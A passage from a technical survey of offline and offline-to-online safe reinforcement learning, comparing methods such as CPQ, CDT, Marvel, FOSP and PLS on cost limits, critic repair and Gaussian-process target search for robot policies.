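Here δ limits how far the two policies may differ in any state, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. A reflects how much costlier the behaviour policy's actions are than the learned policy's. In the favourable case where A is zero, with costs of at most 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows an extra cost of about 1,400, although the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. To guarantee an extra cost of at most 10, δ would have to be about 0.0000005. The learned policy would then be practically a copy of the behaviour policy, and safe only if the behaviour policy was safe.

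Data coverage affects both failures. When Liu and colleagues varied the size of the DSRL datasets, most algorithms incurred less cost with more data. CPQ was among the most sensitive to dataset size, while CDT performed well even with small datasets. The researchers also relabelled some high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward to simulate logging errors. CPQ then earned much less reward and incurred more cost on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

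A policy's safety depends on the mix of logged trajectories as well as their number. In the CDT paper, ordinary offline algorithms with no safety constraint became much safer when trajectories that earned a high reward while breaking the safety limit were removed from the data. This complicates the case for logging violations, because a safety critic needs recorded accidents to learn from, but a policy trained for reward may copy the reckless driving that led to them, especially if it was fast.

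When costs are sparse, a critic is likely to underestimate or overestimate them. An ordinary critic trained on a few accidents near a doorway may predict almost no cost there. A pessimistic method raises the predicted costs, but the data still give little evidence of where the danger ends, so the policy may avoid the doorway entirely. This pessimism can also harm later online training.

Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, argue that many methods turn a limit on the whole episode into a test at each step, which loses information about the episode and can make a policy either overcautious or unsafe. For example, suppose the limit in CPQ is 20, and on one trip in a hundred the robot meets a crowd that it can pass only at a cost of 30. These encounters add just 0.3 to the expected total, but CPQ rejects every action in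 front of the crowd because the predicted remaining cost is above 20. Yet a robot that has already accumulated a cost of 18 passes the test with a predicted remaining cost of 15, even though the total would be 33. Only the test at the first step covers the whole episode. If every action fails that test, they all score zero, and the policy has no reason to prefer the least costly one.

Imitating only the safe trips in the log requires no cost estimate. In the DSRL experiments, this method produced mostly safe policies with low rewards. But when Chemingui and colleagues tightened the cost limit to 5, its policies exceeded the limit on seven of eight tasks. A policy that imitates safe drivers imperfectly has some accidents they did not have, and a few accidents are enough to exceed a tight limit.

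### Results of current methods on DSRL

Recent methods do much better than CPQ and CDT under tight limits. CPQ, CDT, and the methods of Gong and colleagues and Chemingui and colleagues are designed to keep the expected total cost of an episode below a chosen limit. Two methods from November 2026 are designed to prevent all violations, although they were also tested against an average limit.

Gong and colleagues sort whole trajectories into desirable ones, which are safe and earn a high reward, and undesirable ones, which are unsafe or earn little. They train the policy to make desirable trajectories likely and undesirable ones unlikely, using a copy of the behaviour policy as a reference to keep the learned policy near the data. Over all 38 DSRL tasks and three cost limits, the method's average cost was 0.92 times the limit in Safety-Gymnasium, 0.52 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.55 in MetaDrive,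 compared with 1.06, 1.04 and 0.80 for CDT. Although its Safety-Gymnasium average was below the limit, the method exceeded the limit on some of those tasks.

The method of Chemingui and colleagues, O3SRL, keeps the Lagrange multiplier but dispenses with a separate estimate of the policy's cost. It replaces the logged reward with

combined reward = r − λ × (c − (1 − γ) × b)

and runs a standard offline algorithm on the result. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 5, each step has a cost allowance of 0.05, so a safe step earns a bonus of 0.05λ and an unsafe one loses 0.95λ. After every ten updates, the program picks λ again from five fixed values between 0 and 5. It gradually favours the values under which the policy looks worst, which means high ones if the policy is too costly. A coarse choice among five prices turns out to be steadier than continuous adjustment based on a poor cost estimate. With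 a limit of 5, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods whose average cost stayed within the limit on all eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. Safety under such a limit has a price: on the task where a ball has to run down a corridor, raising the limit from 5 to 40 doubled the reward, from 0.25 to 0.53.

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) aims for zero safety violations. Its method, MoViL, finds the states from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely. It starts with all states that are not violations, removes those from which no action leads back into the set, and repeats the removal. States where the robot is touching a wall are excluded at the start, those where it is about to hit the wall are removed in the next round, and those where it is moving too fast to stop in time are removed a few rounds later. Since the log shows only some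 actions, MoViL trains a network to predict whether a logged step was safe and led to a state still in the set.

The robot's default policy imitates the highest-reward fifth of the logged trajectories whose cost is at most 10. If a second network gives the policy's action a safety score of at least 0.99, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot compares that action with nine variations and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. This resembles the recovery policies that protect an agent during online learning, except that every part is learned from the log.

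Wang and Zhang tested MoViL on 17 tasks with an average cost limit of 10, and it met the limit on all of them. Its highest average cost was 1.1 per episode, though the method aims for zero. Imitation alone earned more reward on the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, but its cost was close to the limit, so most of the reduction in cost comes from the safety check. They also prove that every state the method identifies as safe is truly safe, provided that the log contains enough safe continuations, the network's errors are small, and the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is not the case in a corridor full of people.

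The other zero-violation method is FOCAL, from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Its hazard critic predicts the worst future violation instead of the total cost. Where the critic predicts that the robot can avoid all violations, the policy learns to raise reward, and elsewhere it learns to reduce the worst violation. In both cases it stays near the logged actions. When the robot runs, the policy generates several actions, which vary less the closer the robot is to danger. The robot takes the most rewarding action that the critic predicts is safe, or the least hazardous one if none is.

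FOCAL kept its average cost within the limit on all 26 tasks. The limit was 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. However, its reward was about zero on the two tasks where a car presses buttons, so caution still made the policy useless there. On one driving task, its cost was 94% of the limit. Keswani and colleagues say that their results concern average cost and do not show that the policy was safe in every state.

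The table compares the methods on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, with costs converted back to totals per episode. The figures for CPQ and CDT come from Chemingui and colleagues, and those for each other method come from the paper that introduced it.

| Method | Goal | Limit in the test | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | Low expected cost | 5 | 0.30 | 4.1 | 3 |
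| CDT | Low expected cost | 5 | 0.61 | 10.3 | 6 |
| O3SRL | Low expected cost | 5 | 0.51 | 0.8 | 0 |
| FOCAL | No violations | 5 | 0.54 | 0.8 | 0 |
| MoViL | No violations | 10 | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column are less reassuring than they look, because each result is an average over three training runs, and a company would deploy the policy from only one. Lifetime safety applies to that policy, and a safer policy from another run does not make up for its violations. On the task where a drone has to run down a corridor, O3SRL's cost averaged 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs cannot be negative, three runs can have that average and spread only if two had costs of about zero and the third had a cost of about 2.04 times the limit. On a task where a car drives to goals, FOCAL's cost averaged 0.65 times the limit, with a standard deviation of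 1.10, so at least one of its policies must also have exceeded the limit.

Results for the same method also differ widely between papers. On the task where a car runs down a corridor, Chemingui and colleagues report an average cost of 1 for CPQ, while Keswani and colleagues report 52, both with a limit of 5. On four other tasks, the two papers from November 2026 give CPQ identical costs relative to the limit, although one uses a limit of 10 and the other a limit of 5. Independent tests are unlikely to produce such a match, so some of these figures were probably not measured under the stated limit. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons across papers, including those in the table.

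The researchers could all check their policies in a simulator, and some used the results to choose settings. In MoViL, one setting determines how much support a state needs in the log to count as safe. On one drone task, raising it from 0.005 to 0.2 reduced cost substantially, but at 0.3 the cost rose again. Wang and Zhang chose 0.1 after seeing results like these. A company with only a log would have to choose a setting without testing it or try out policies in the building.

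## Continuing training online from an offline policy

A policy trained only on logged data tends to be either overcautious or less safe than its critic networks predicted. Further training in the building could correct both faults. The most direct method starts an ordinary online algorithm from the pretrained networks and lets it change every weight. Each update produces an untested policy, so the safety of the pretrained policy is little evidence that the robot's tenth or hundredth policy will be safe.

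### When a warm start goes wrong

Chen and colleagues tried this direct version, a warm start, on BallCircle, a task in which a ball earns reward for circling within bounds. They pretrained a policy and two critics with CPQ and used all three to initialize a standard Lagrangian algorithm with a cost limit of 20. The pretrained policy earned 166 per episode at a cost of 11, so it could have taken more risks for more reward. But the agent became more cautious, and after 100 updates (300 episodes) it earned 55 at a cost of zero. After 500 updates it earned 177, hardly more than at the start, while an agent trained from scratch earned 242. The agent trained from scratch had a cost of 89 after 100 updates, so the warm start did prevent early violations. However, using the pretrained policy without further training would also have prevented them, and would have earned more reward during early training.

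This excess of caution is unusual. The table gives reward and cost per episode for the eight settings in the main comparison, averaged over five runs. "Early" means a fifth of the way through online training. BEAR is another offline algorithm, here combined with a Lagrange multiplier, and Marvel is the method Chen and colleagues developed in response to the problem.

| Task (pretraining) | Pretrained | Warm start, early | Warm start, end | Marvel, early | Marvel, end |
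|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle (CPQ) | 166 / 11 | 55 / 0 | 177 / 18.5 | 580 / 19.2 | 604 / 19.8 |
| BallRun (CPQ) | 262 / 3 | 346 / 22.1 | 132 / 23.0 | 276 / 5.8 | 307 / 5.5 |
| CarCircle (CPQ) | 265 / 14 | 73 / 71.1 | 142 / 24.1 | 331 / 18.8 | 341 / 19.5 |
| CarRun (CPQ) | 544 / 72 | 384 / 64.4 | 391 / 16.9 | 538 / 17.0 | 548 / 18.2 |
| AntCircle (CPQ) | 4 / 39 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 6 / 0.9 |
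| HalfCheetah (CPQ) | 113 / 17 | 1,696 / 180.5 | 974 / 15.4 | 1,344 / 19.2 | 1,545 / 20.0 |
| BallCircle (BEAR) | 394 / 19 | 175 / 101.9 | 440 / 100.0 | 621 / 19.2 | 552 / 15.2 |
| CarRun (BEAR) | 270 / 17 | 399 / 38.1 | 204 / 50.1 | 410 / 60.0 | 511 / 19.2 |

Six of the pretrained policies started within the cost limit, but after a warm start, five of them exceeded it at the first checkpoint. On CarCircle, the cost rose from 14 to 71 while the reward fell by almost three quarters. On BallCircle, the policy pretrained with BEAR had a cost of about 100 at both checkpoints. A warm start can therefore remove a pretrained policy's caution, although it can also preserve too much of it. The paper's main text and appendix describe different multiplier updates for the warm start, so a slow multiplier may have caused some of these violations.

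Chen and colleagues blame two mismatches between offline and online training. One is in the critics. CPQ raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions, and because most logged steps cost nothing, its cost critic predicts almost no cost for familiar ones. This discourages a policy that relies on the critic from trying actions outside the log. The researchers compared each critic's ranking of state-action pairs with the totals the policy achieved in simulation, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order. On states from the BallCircle log, the cost critic scored 0.17 and the reward critic −0.39. On CarRun, they scored −0.43 and −0.51. The negative scores mean that three of the four critics tended to rank pairs in the wrong order.

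The other mismatch is in the Lagrange multiplier. CPQ doesn't produce one, and a multiplier from another offline method may be useless online. On BallCircle, BEAR finished pretraining with a multiplier of about 1,500, while online training needed about 0.65. With a multiplier of 1,500, the penalty for one unsafe step would be more than twice the reward that the best policy earns in an episode.

On BallCircle, the reward critic probably did more harm than the cost critic. A multiplier that starts at zero stays at or near zero while the cost is under the limit, so the cost critic has almost no influence on the policy, however pessimistic it is. Pessimism could still affect the policy through the reward critic, because CPQ trains that critic to ignore any reward that follows an action that seems dangerous.

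### Re-evaluating the critics on the log

Marvel first repairs the critics without running the robot. It keeps the pretrained policy π₀ fixed and trains both critics further on the log to predict that policy's rewards and costs, this time with no penalty for unfamiliar actions. The training targets are:

reward target = r + γ × E[Q(s′, a′) − α × log π₀(a′ | s′)]

cost target = c + γ × E[Qc(s′, a′) − α_c × log π₀(a′ | s′)]

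Without the logarithms, these are ordinary Bellman targets. −log π₀ is larger for actions that the policy rarely takes, so on average the extra terms raise the reward and cost predictions more in states where the policy's choice of action is more random. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.001 and α_c to 0.0005. They make the reward bonus larger so that the agent explores more in its early updates, when the multiplier is still small. The smaller cost bonus should keep the cost critic's predictions more accurate.

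They also prove a bound on the remaining error. After K rounds of re-evaluation, with high probability:

critic error ≤ √(M × ε) / (1 − γ) + γ^K × initial error

Here ε is the error from limited data and an imperfect network. M is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the pretrained policy visits a pair to how often the behaviour policy does. With γ = 0.99, the second term falls by 99% in about 460 rounds. The first term does not shrink, and dividing by 1 − γ multiplies it by 100. If the pretrained policy ever takes an action that never appears in the log, M is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

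The measured rankings are consistent with this. On logged states, the correlations rose to 0.83 for both the reward and cost critics on BallCircle, and to 0.83 for reward and 0.49 for cost on CarRun. From random starting points, many of them outside the log, they reached 0.57 for reward and 0.36 for cost on BallCircle, but only −0.01 and 0.13 on CarRun. The CarRun critics' estimates still hardly distinguished dangerous unfamiliar actions from harmless ones.

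On BallCircle, the full procedure ended with a reward of 604, and every version with a part removed or changed did worse. Without the logarithmic terms, the reward was 511, and with only the reward critic re-evaluated, it was 365. Re-evaluating only the cost critic gave 64, well below the pretrained policy's 166, which supports the suspicion that the reward critic was the main obstacle on this task. All of these versions stayed within the cost limit. A version that discarded the pretrained critics and trained new ones on the log reached a reward of only 1 at a cost of 51, so even badly ordered critics contained useful information. Re-evaluating only the reward critic is risky, however, since that version's cost rose sharply past the limit on CarRun.

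### A controller that adjusts itself

Once the robot goes online, Marvel sets the multiplier with a smoothed version of the PID rule from Stooke and colleagues, with its weights K_P, K_I and K_D. A fixed set of weights has to suit both a policy far over the limit and one just below it, so Marvel also changes the weights during training:

K_P ← K_P × (1 + 0.05 × (average cost − b) / average cost)

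K_D ← K_D × (1 + 0.05 × standard deviation of cost / average cost)

K_I follows the same rule as K_P. The averages cover a short window of recent costs, and each weight stays between 0.1 and 10 times its initial value. With a limit of 20, both weights rise by 3.75% per update when the average cost is 80 and fall by 5% when it is 10.

Dividing by the average cost means that the weights can never rise by more than 5% per update but can fall much faster. An average cost of 1 would cut them by 95%, to the lower bound. A robot that starts with a very safe policy therefore soon has a controller at a tenth of its initial strength. If the robot's cost then climbs, the weights need at least 48 updates to recover. Chen and colleagues found that varying the coefficient of 0.05 between 0.01 and 0.5 changed the final results little, but final results would not reveal a slow response at the start.

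Neither critic repair nor the new controller worked well alone. With the new controller but unrepaired critics, learning stalled much as it did after a plain warm start. Hand-picking the initial multiplier without repairing the critics helped somewhat, but not enough. With repaired critics and the standard multiplier update, the cost took far longer to fall. An ordinary PID controller with fixed weights kept the average cost near the limit, but the cost often swung well above it.

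### What exploration does to early violations

With both remedies, Marvel finished within the limit in all eight settings. On BallCircle and CarCircle, it nearly reached its final performance within 20 updates (60 episodes). On CarRun, it kept the pretrained policy's reward and cut its safety cost from 72 to 18. It made little progress on AntRun, an additional task, and Chen and colleagues think the agent explored too little there.

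Some of the gain did not require online learning. CDT, the return-conditioned method, trained only on logged data and earned a reward of 522 on BallCircle, 86% of Marvel's final reward, at a safety cost of 18.3. On CarCircle it earned 96% of Marvel's final reward, also within the cost limit. A large improvement from fine-tuning may therefore simply reflect a weak offline policy. But on the other four tasks in that comparison, CDT's offline policy exceeded the limit, so online correction would still have been useful.

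A more serious concern is that cost may spike at the start of fine-tuning, before the controller brings it down. Marvel improves by exploring, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that repairing the critics raises the risk of violations. They report that the repaired critics tend to be too optimistic about unfamiliar actions. Offline methods are designed to avoid this error, but Chen and colleagues welcome it because it encourages exploration. For most settings, the first checkpoint in the table comes too late to show such a spike. On CarRun with BEAR, however, cost rose from 17 for the pretrained policy to 60 after 300 episodes of fine-tuning, which was three times the limit and higher than after a plain warm start. If the robot had kept its pretrained policy, it would have stayed within the limit, at about half of the eventual reward.

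Chen and colleagues plot the highest reward reached so far against the total cost incurred, and Marvel achieves the most reward for any given total cost. This is a better measure than final cost because it includes all the cost incurred during training. But it counts cost below the limit as well as above it, and the policy that reached the highest reward may have exceeded the limit.

A pessimistic critic treats everything missing from the log alike. Suppose the delivery robot's log contains no trips through the gap between a person and a wall or through an empty side corridor. CPQ predicts a high cost for both. The prediction is correct for the gap, but for the corridor it keeps the robot from taking a shorter route. Repairing the critics removes both predictions, and since the log has no outcome for either route, the robot can tell them apart only by trying them. Any method that improves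 on the log has to give up some justified caution along with the unjustified. Its designers can choose how quickly this happens and what to keep as a fallback.

### Keeping the old policy in play

*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the pretrained policy itself in reserve. Its agents see only 64-by-64-pixel camera images, so FOSP first learns a world model, a network that compresses each image into a state and predicts the next state, the reward and the cost. The agent can then practise on 15-step sequences predicted by the model, which reduces the number of real steps it needs.

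FOSP also trains a reachability estimate u(s), the chance that the policy will avoid every violation from state s onward. Online, this estimate decides how far each action's reward and cost count in training:

weight of an action = 10 × [u(s) × A(s, a) − (1 − u(s)) × Ac(s, a)]

A and Ac are the extra reward and extra cost expected from the action, compared with what the policy would get on average in that state. Suppose that for the delivery robot, speeding up brings an extra reward of 0.1 and an extra cost of 0.2. In an open corridor with u = 0.9, the weight is 0.7, and training makes speeding up more likely. Close behind a person, with u = 0.2, the weight is −1.4, and training makes it less likely. A Lagrange multiplier would put the same price on cost in both places. (FOSP adds a Lagrangian penalty as well.)

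For the move online, FOSP freezes the pretrained policy and starts a new one beside it, a technique called policy expansion. At each step both policies propose an action, and each proposal gets a score:

score = Q(s, a) / largest possible total reward − Qc(s, a) / largest possible total cost

The agent then picks one proposal at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score / T). When the new policy's proposal scores lower, the old policy is more likely to act, by an amount that depends on the temperature T, which the paper lists as 10. If rewards are never negative, scores lie between −1 and 1. Used as written, that temperature would make the choice between the trained and untrained policies almost random, since even the best possible action would be chosen over the worst only 55% of the time. But the agent's reward barely fell in the early stages on most tasks, so the software may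 apply the temperature differently. Removing policy expansion made the transition less stable.

Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs per task. They plot learning curves over 750,000 steps of fine-tuning and, unusually, also tabulate the cost at several points up to 500,000 steps.

| Task | Reward, start to end | Cost at start | After 20,000 steps | After 50,000 | After 100,000 | After 500,000 |
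|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.7 to 21.5 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| PointButton1 | 14.7 to 18.1 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| PointPush1 | 4.1 to 13.3 | 18.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 8.1 to 13.6 | 7.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CarGoal2 | 10.1 to 14.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

On four tasks, the cost was lower at every later checkpoint than at the start. On PointGoal1, where the pretrained policy was already nearly safe, the cost more than doubled before it fell. All these costs are below the usual limit of 25 for such tasks, but the target in FOSP is zero.

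Without pretraining, the same algorithm earned less reward and incurred more cost on every task after a million online steps than the pretrained version did after 500,000. The comparison with SafeDreamer, an earlier safe algorithm that also uses a world model, is less clear. Cao and colleagues write that SafeDreamer performed better than FOSP when it trained purely online, though with more violations. But in their table of results after 500,000 steps, FOSP has both a higher average reward (16.6 against 12.9) and a lower average cost (0.54 against 1.77). The remark about performance may refer to the longer training curves. The paper consistently reports more violations for the purely online agent.

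These figures exclude the violations incurred in producing the log. Each task's log held 600 trajectories, a third from a random policy, a third from a safe policy and a third from an unsafe one. The safe and unsafe policies each came from an agent trained online for 1.5 million steps, three times as long as the fine-tuning in the table. The mix of trajectories also affected fine-tuning. When the log contained only safe trajectories, the world model learned to predict that no action would cause a violation, and the agent started fine-tuning with a reckless policy. A log of only unsafe trajectories made the agent too cautious to do the task. Adding random trajectories helped in both cases.

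FOSP was also tested on a real robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. Its offline data came from 200 remote-controlled movements, 50 of which touched an obstacle. Cao and colleagues then changed the shape of the obstacles, the shape of the target, or the number of obstacles, and tested the arm 20 times on each new task. The arm hit something in 50–60% of tests before fine-tuning, 40–45% during it, and 20–30% afterwards, while the success rate rose from 20–40% to 50–65%. Fine-tuning took only 40 updates, but an arm that still hits something in at least a fifth of its attempts could not work next to people. A frozen policy is a useful fallback only in environments similar to those it was trained on. In simulation, FOSP failed when the new environment looked very different, because the agent no longer recognised hazards or goals.

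### Other things to hold fixed

Guided Online Distillation, which Chen and colleagues describe as the only earlier work on offline-to-online safe reinforcement learning, keeps a large pretrained transformer as a guide while a new policy learns. It follows Jump-start RL, in which the guide acts first and the learner gradually takes over. Chen and colleagues tested Jump-start RL with a small network as the guide, and on BallCircle it ended training with a cost of 165 and almost no reward. Plain policy expansion, on which FOSP's version is based, also earned no reward there and ended with a cost of 40. Chen and colleagues attribute both failures to unrepaired critics. Because the guide was not a large transformer, the Jump-start RL result is weak evidence about Guided Online Distillation itself, but it does show that a safe guide cannot protect a learner once the learner is in control.

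A fixed rule can protect the agent, if someone can write one. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents RLPD-GX, a method in which the policy may propose any action and a "guardian" replaces each proposal with the nearest action on a list of safe ones. The critics also consider only safe actions when they predict future reward, so they learn the value of what the agent can actually do. This allows the policy to change freely without weakening the rule. Cai and colleagues tested the method on Atari video games, where such rules are easy to state. In difficult situations after training, agents with the guardian still committed violations, but they lasted a median of 9,634 steps before the first one, compared with 4,156 for the best rival method, a learned classifier that blocks actions.

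Swaminathan and Hazra (2026), in *SPAARS*, hold the robot's repertoire fixed, though only for a while. They train a decoder that turns short codes into actions resembling those in the log, then freeze it. Online, the agent first learns which codes to choose, so whatever it does looks like something a demonstrator did. Meanwhile a second policy, which outputs actions directly, learns to imitate the first. Control then passes to it gradually:

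action = (1 − w) × decoded action + w × direct action

The weight w rises from 0 to 1. As long as the second policy is a close imitation, the blend stays close to the decoded action, and Swaminathan and Hazra prove a bound on the difference. But the second policy starts to optimize for reward during the handover, and blending can then be dangerous. If one policy would pass a person on the left and the other on the right, their average drives straight at the person. On a hopping robot, the return dipped during the handover before rising well above its starting level. Another version chooses one policy or the other in each state instead of blending them, and it uses the second policy only where several critics all rate it higher.

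In the paper, "safe" means close to the demonstrations. The experiments report returns but not safety violations, so they show that a robot can outperform the demonstrations but not how many accidents this would cause. If the demonstrations include reckless driving, the first phase allows the robot to reproduce it.

*PREFINE* goes in the opposite direction from Marvel, starting with a policy that earns a high reward and making it safer. Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) do this entirely on logged data, so fine-tuning causes no violations at all. They use pairs of actions in the same state, a safer one a⁺ and a riskier one a⁻, and compare the new policy π with a frozen copy of the original, π_ref:

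D = log [π(a⁺) / π_ref(a⁺)] − log [π(a⁻) / π_ref(a⁻)]

Training makes the safer action more likely, relative to the riskier one, than it was under the original policy. Another term rewards the policy for imitating logged trajectories that were both safe and successful, and performance collapsed without it. People only need to say which trajectory is safer, without rating the danger numerically. Verma and colleagues report 60% to 92% fewer violations and catastrophic failures, with little loss of reward.

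Each pair contains one action from the log and one from the current policy. The method assumes that the policy's action is worse than a logged action from a safe trajectory and better than one from an unsafe trajectory. This assumption is often wrong. On a running task, about 62% of the comparisons still had contradictory safety labels late in the period the researchers examined. Because the policy never acts online, it cannot discover dangers missing from the log.

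The studies also differ in when they looked for harm, which limits how far anyone can compare them.

| Method | What stays fixed | What changes | When the study measures cost or violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvel | Nothing, once online | Policy, critics and multiplier | During and after fine-tuning |
| FOSP | The old policy, as an alternative | New policy, critics and world model | During and after fine-tuning |
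| RLPD-GX | The rule for safe actions | Policy and critics | After training |
| SPAARS | The decoder | Two policies and the critics | Not in its experiments |
| PREFINE | A reference copy of the policy | The policy, using logged data only | After fine-tuning |

Even the Marvel and FOSP studies do not count the episodes that exceeded the cost limit. Marvel's final costs of 19.8, 19.5 and 20.0 are averages over five runs, and the limit was 20, so some of the individual policies probably exceeded it.

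## Keeping the policy fixed online and tuning only its targets

Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), by Wachi and colleagues, trains a return-conditioned policy on logged data using the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), then freezes all its weights. Online, PLS adjusts only two of the policy's inputs, the target reward and the target cost.

The targets need adjusting because CDT often misses them. In the PLS experiments, a target cost of 20 led to an average cost of about 45 on Ant-Circle, where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, and about 2 on a task with a hopping robot. A lower target might have made the first robot safe, and a higher one might have let the second earn more reward. But nobody knows in advance how far to move a target, and a robot breaks the limit if it tries one that is too high. PLS therefore has to predict the cost a target will lead to before the robot tries it.

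### Predicting the cost of an untried target

Suppose the delivery robot runs with a target cost of 5 and its average cost is 6. With a target of 7, its cost will probably be similar, but with a target of 30 it could be almost anything. A Gaussian process (GP) quantifies this intuition. It is a probability distribution over functions, here the curves that might relate the target cost to the actual cost. Under a GP, the actual costs at any finite set of targets follow a joint normal distribution, which is the bell curve extended to several dimensions.

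Two choices define a GP before any measurement. The prior mean is the best guess at each target. The kernel k describes how closely the costs at two targets z and z′ are related. PLS uses a common kernel:

k(z, z′) = prior variance × exp(−distance² / (2 × length-scale²))

The prior variance reflects how far the costs may lie from the prior mean, and the length-scale determines how far from a target its measured cost is still informative. Wachi and colleagues use a length-scale of 5 for cost, so the costs at two targets have a correlation of 0.92 if the targets are 2 apart, 0.61 if 5 apart and 0.01 if 15 apart.

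A measurement at target z₁ changes the prediction at every other target z:

weight = k(z, z₁) / (prior variance + noise variance)

predicted cost at z = prior mean + weight × (measured cost − prior mean)

remaining variance at z = prior variance − weight × k(z, z₁)

Suppose the prior mean is 20, the prior variance is 25 and the noise variance is 1, and the robot measures a cost of 6 at target 5. The kernel value between targets 5 and 7 is 23.1, so the weight for target 7 is 23.1 / 26 = 0.89. Its predicted cost falls from 20 to 7.6 and its standard deviation from 5 to 2.1. For target 10, the weight is only 0.58, so the predicted cost is 11.8 and the standard deviation is still 4.0. With more measurements, the same calculation uses matrices.

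PLS fits one GP to cost and another to reward, averaging each measurement over 20 episodes. It models the frozen policy's single true cost curve as random because the curve depends on the log. If the human drivers had made different trips, training would have produced a different policy with a different curve. Wachi and colleagues prove that, with a large log and a nearly deterministic environment, the gap between target and actual returns approximately follows a GP.

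### The safety margin and the growing safe set

A predicted cost just below the limit b is not good enough, because the prediction may be wrong. PLS adds a margin to get an upper bound u:

u(z) = predicted cost + α × standard deviation

α = √(2 × ln(M × j² × π² / (6Δ)))

Here M is the number of candidate targets, j is the round of measurement, Δ is the permitted chance of failure and π is the constant 3.14. The formula divides Δ among the candidates and rounds. Each round's share is proportional to 1/j², so the total never exceeds Δ, however long the search lasts.

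With 100 candidates and Δ = 0.05, α is about 4.0 in the first round. If the limit is 20 and the standard deviation at some target is 2, the margin is 8, so the robot may try that target only if its predicted cost is below about 12. α rises slowly, to 5.0 in the tenth round and 5.9 in the hundredth, but the margin can still shrink because measurements reduce the standard deviation. PLS should need far fewer episodes than DOPE because it needs a margin only for each target on a list, while DOPE needs a similar one for every action in every state.

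The simplest way to use these bounds is to try only targets whose own upper bound is within the limit. The table continues the example, with 100 whole-number target costs starting at 5 and a fixed target reward. After the first measurement, targets 5 to 7 are safe. The robot tests 7 next, because its cost is the most uncertain of the three, and measures a cost of 8.

| Target cost | Predicted cost after one measurement | Upper bound after one measurement | Upper bound after two |
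|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| 7 | 7.6 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 8.8 | 21.3 | 15.2 |
| 9 | 10.2 | 25.5 | 19.3 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 29.3 | 23.7 |

The second measurement adds targets 8 and 9 to the safe set, although the robot has tried neither. Target 10 is not added yet, even though its predicted cost is far below 20.

The rule that Wachi and colleagues publish is less direct. A candidate z′ joins the safe set if some target z already in the set satisfies

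u(z) + L × distance between z and z′ ≤ b

L is the Lipschitz constant, the most the actual cost can rise when the target moves by one unit. If L is 2, the bound of 10.8 at target 5 makes every target within 4.6 of 5 safe, which again means targets up to 9.

Bayesian optimisation uses a model like this to choose the next measurement, and the safe version goes back to a 2015 algorithm called SafeOpt. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) lists uses ranging from robot controllers to deep brain stimulation, where an unsafe setting could harm a patient. SafeOpt mixes exploration and optimisation, while PLS has two stages, like the algorithm in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018).

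In the first stage, the robot looks for safe targets. It considers the targets in the safe set that might help enlarge the set, and tests the one with the widest interval between its lower and upper bounds on cost. This stage ends when none of those intervals is wider than a chosen tolerance. In the second stage, the robot looks for reward by repeatedly picking the safe target with the highest upper bound on reward. This choice is optimistic about reward but still pessimistic about cost. After a set number of rounds, the robot keeps its last target for long-term operation.

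### What the theorems guarantee

The safety theorem covers every target z that the robot tries:

Pr( C(π_z) ≤ b for every target tried ) ≥ 1 − Δ

C(π_z) is the expected cost of an episode with target z. The robot takes no actions during offline training, so safety online amounts to lifetime safety. The guarantee holds because, with probability at least 1 − Δ, the true cost of every candidate lies within its interval in every round. In that case, the cost at z is at most u(z), and the cost at z′ is higher by at most L times the distance between z and z′. The rule admits z′ only if u(z) plus this maximum increase is within the limit.

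Several premises stand behind this result:

- The starting target is safe.
- The true cost curve is a draw from the GP that the robot uses, with the right mean and kernel.
- Measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, with a known variance.
- L is no smaller than the fastest rate at which cost really rises.
- The relation between target and cost doesn't change, so the building and the people in it behave as they did during the search.

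The second theorem concerns reward. With probability at least 1 − Δ, at least one of the tested targets earns within E of the best reachable target, once the number of measurements N in the second stage is large enough that

4 × √(G × ln(M × π² × N² / (6Δ)) / (N × ln(1 + 1/noise variance))) ≤ E

G, the information gain, measures how much we can learn about the reward curve from N measurements. The bound is loose. If the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, G is 10, and M and Δ are as before, guaranteeing an E of 1 (one prior standard deviation) takes about 5,900 measurements. That is enough to test every candidate more than 50 times, and at 20 episodes per measurement it takes almost 120,000 episodes. Wachi and colleagues say their GPs needed fairly little data in practice.

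The restriction to reachable targets matters. If targets up to 12 are safe, those from 13 to 15 are unsafe, and 16 is safe and earns the most, the robot will probably never reach 16, because the safe set grows outwards from the start. The published procedure also doesn't quite match the theorem. It keeps the last target tested, whereas the theorem guarantees that one of the tested targets is nearly the best. Keeping the tested target with the best results would easily fix this.

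### The experiments

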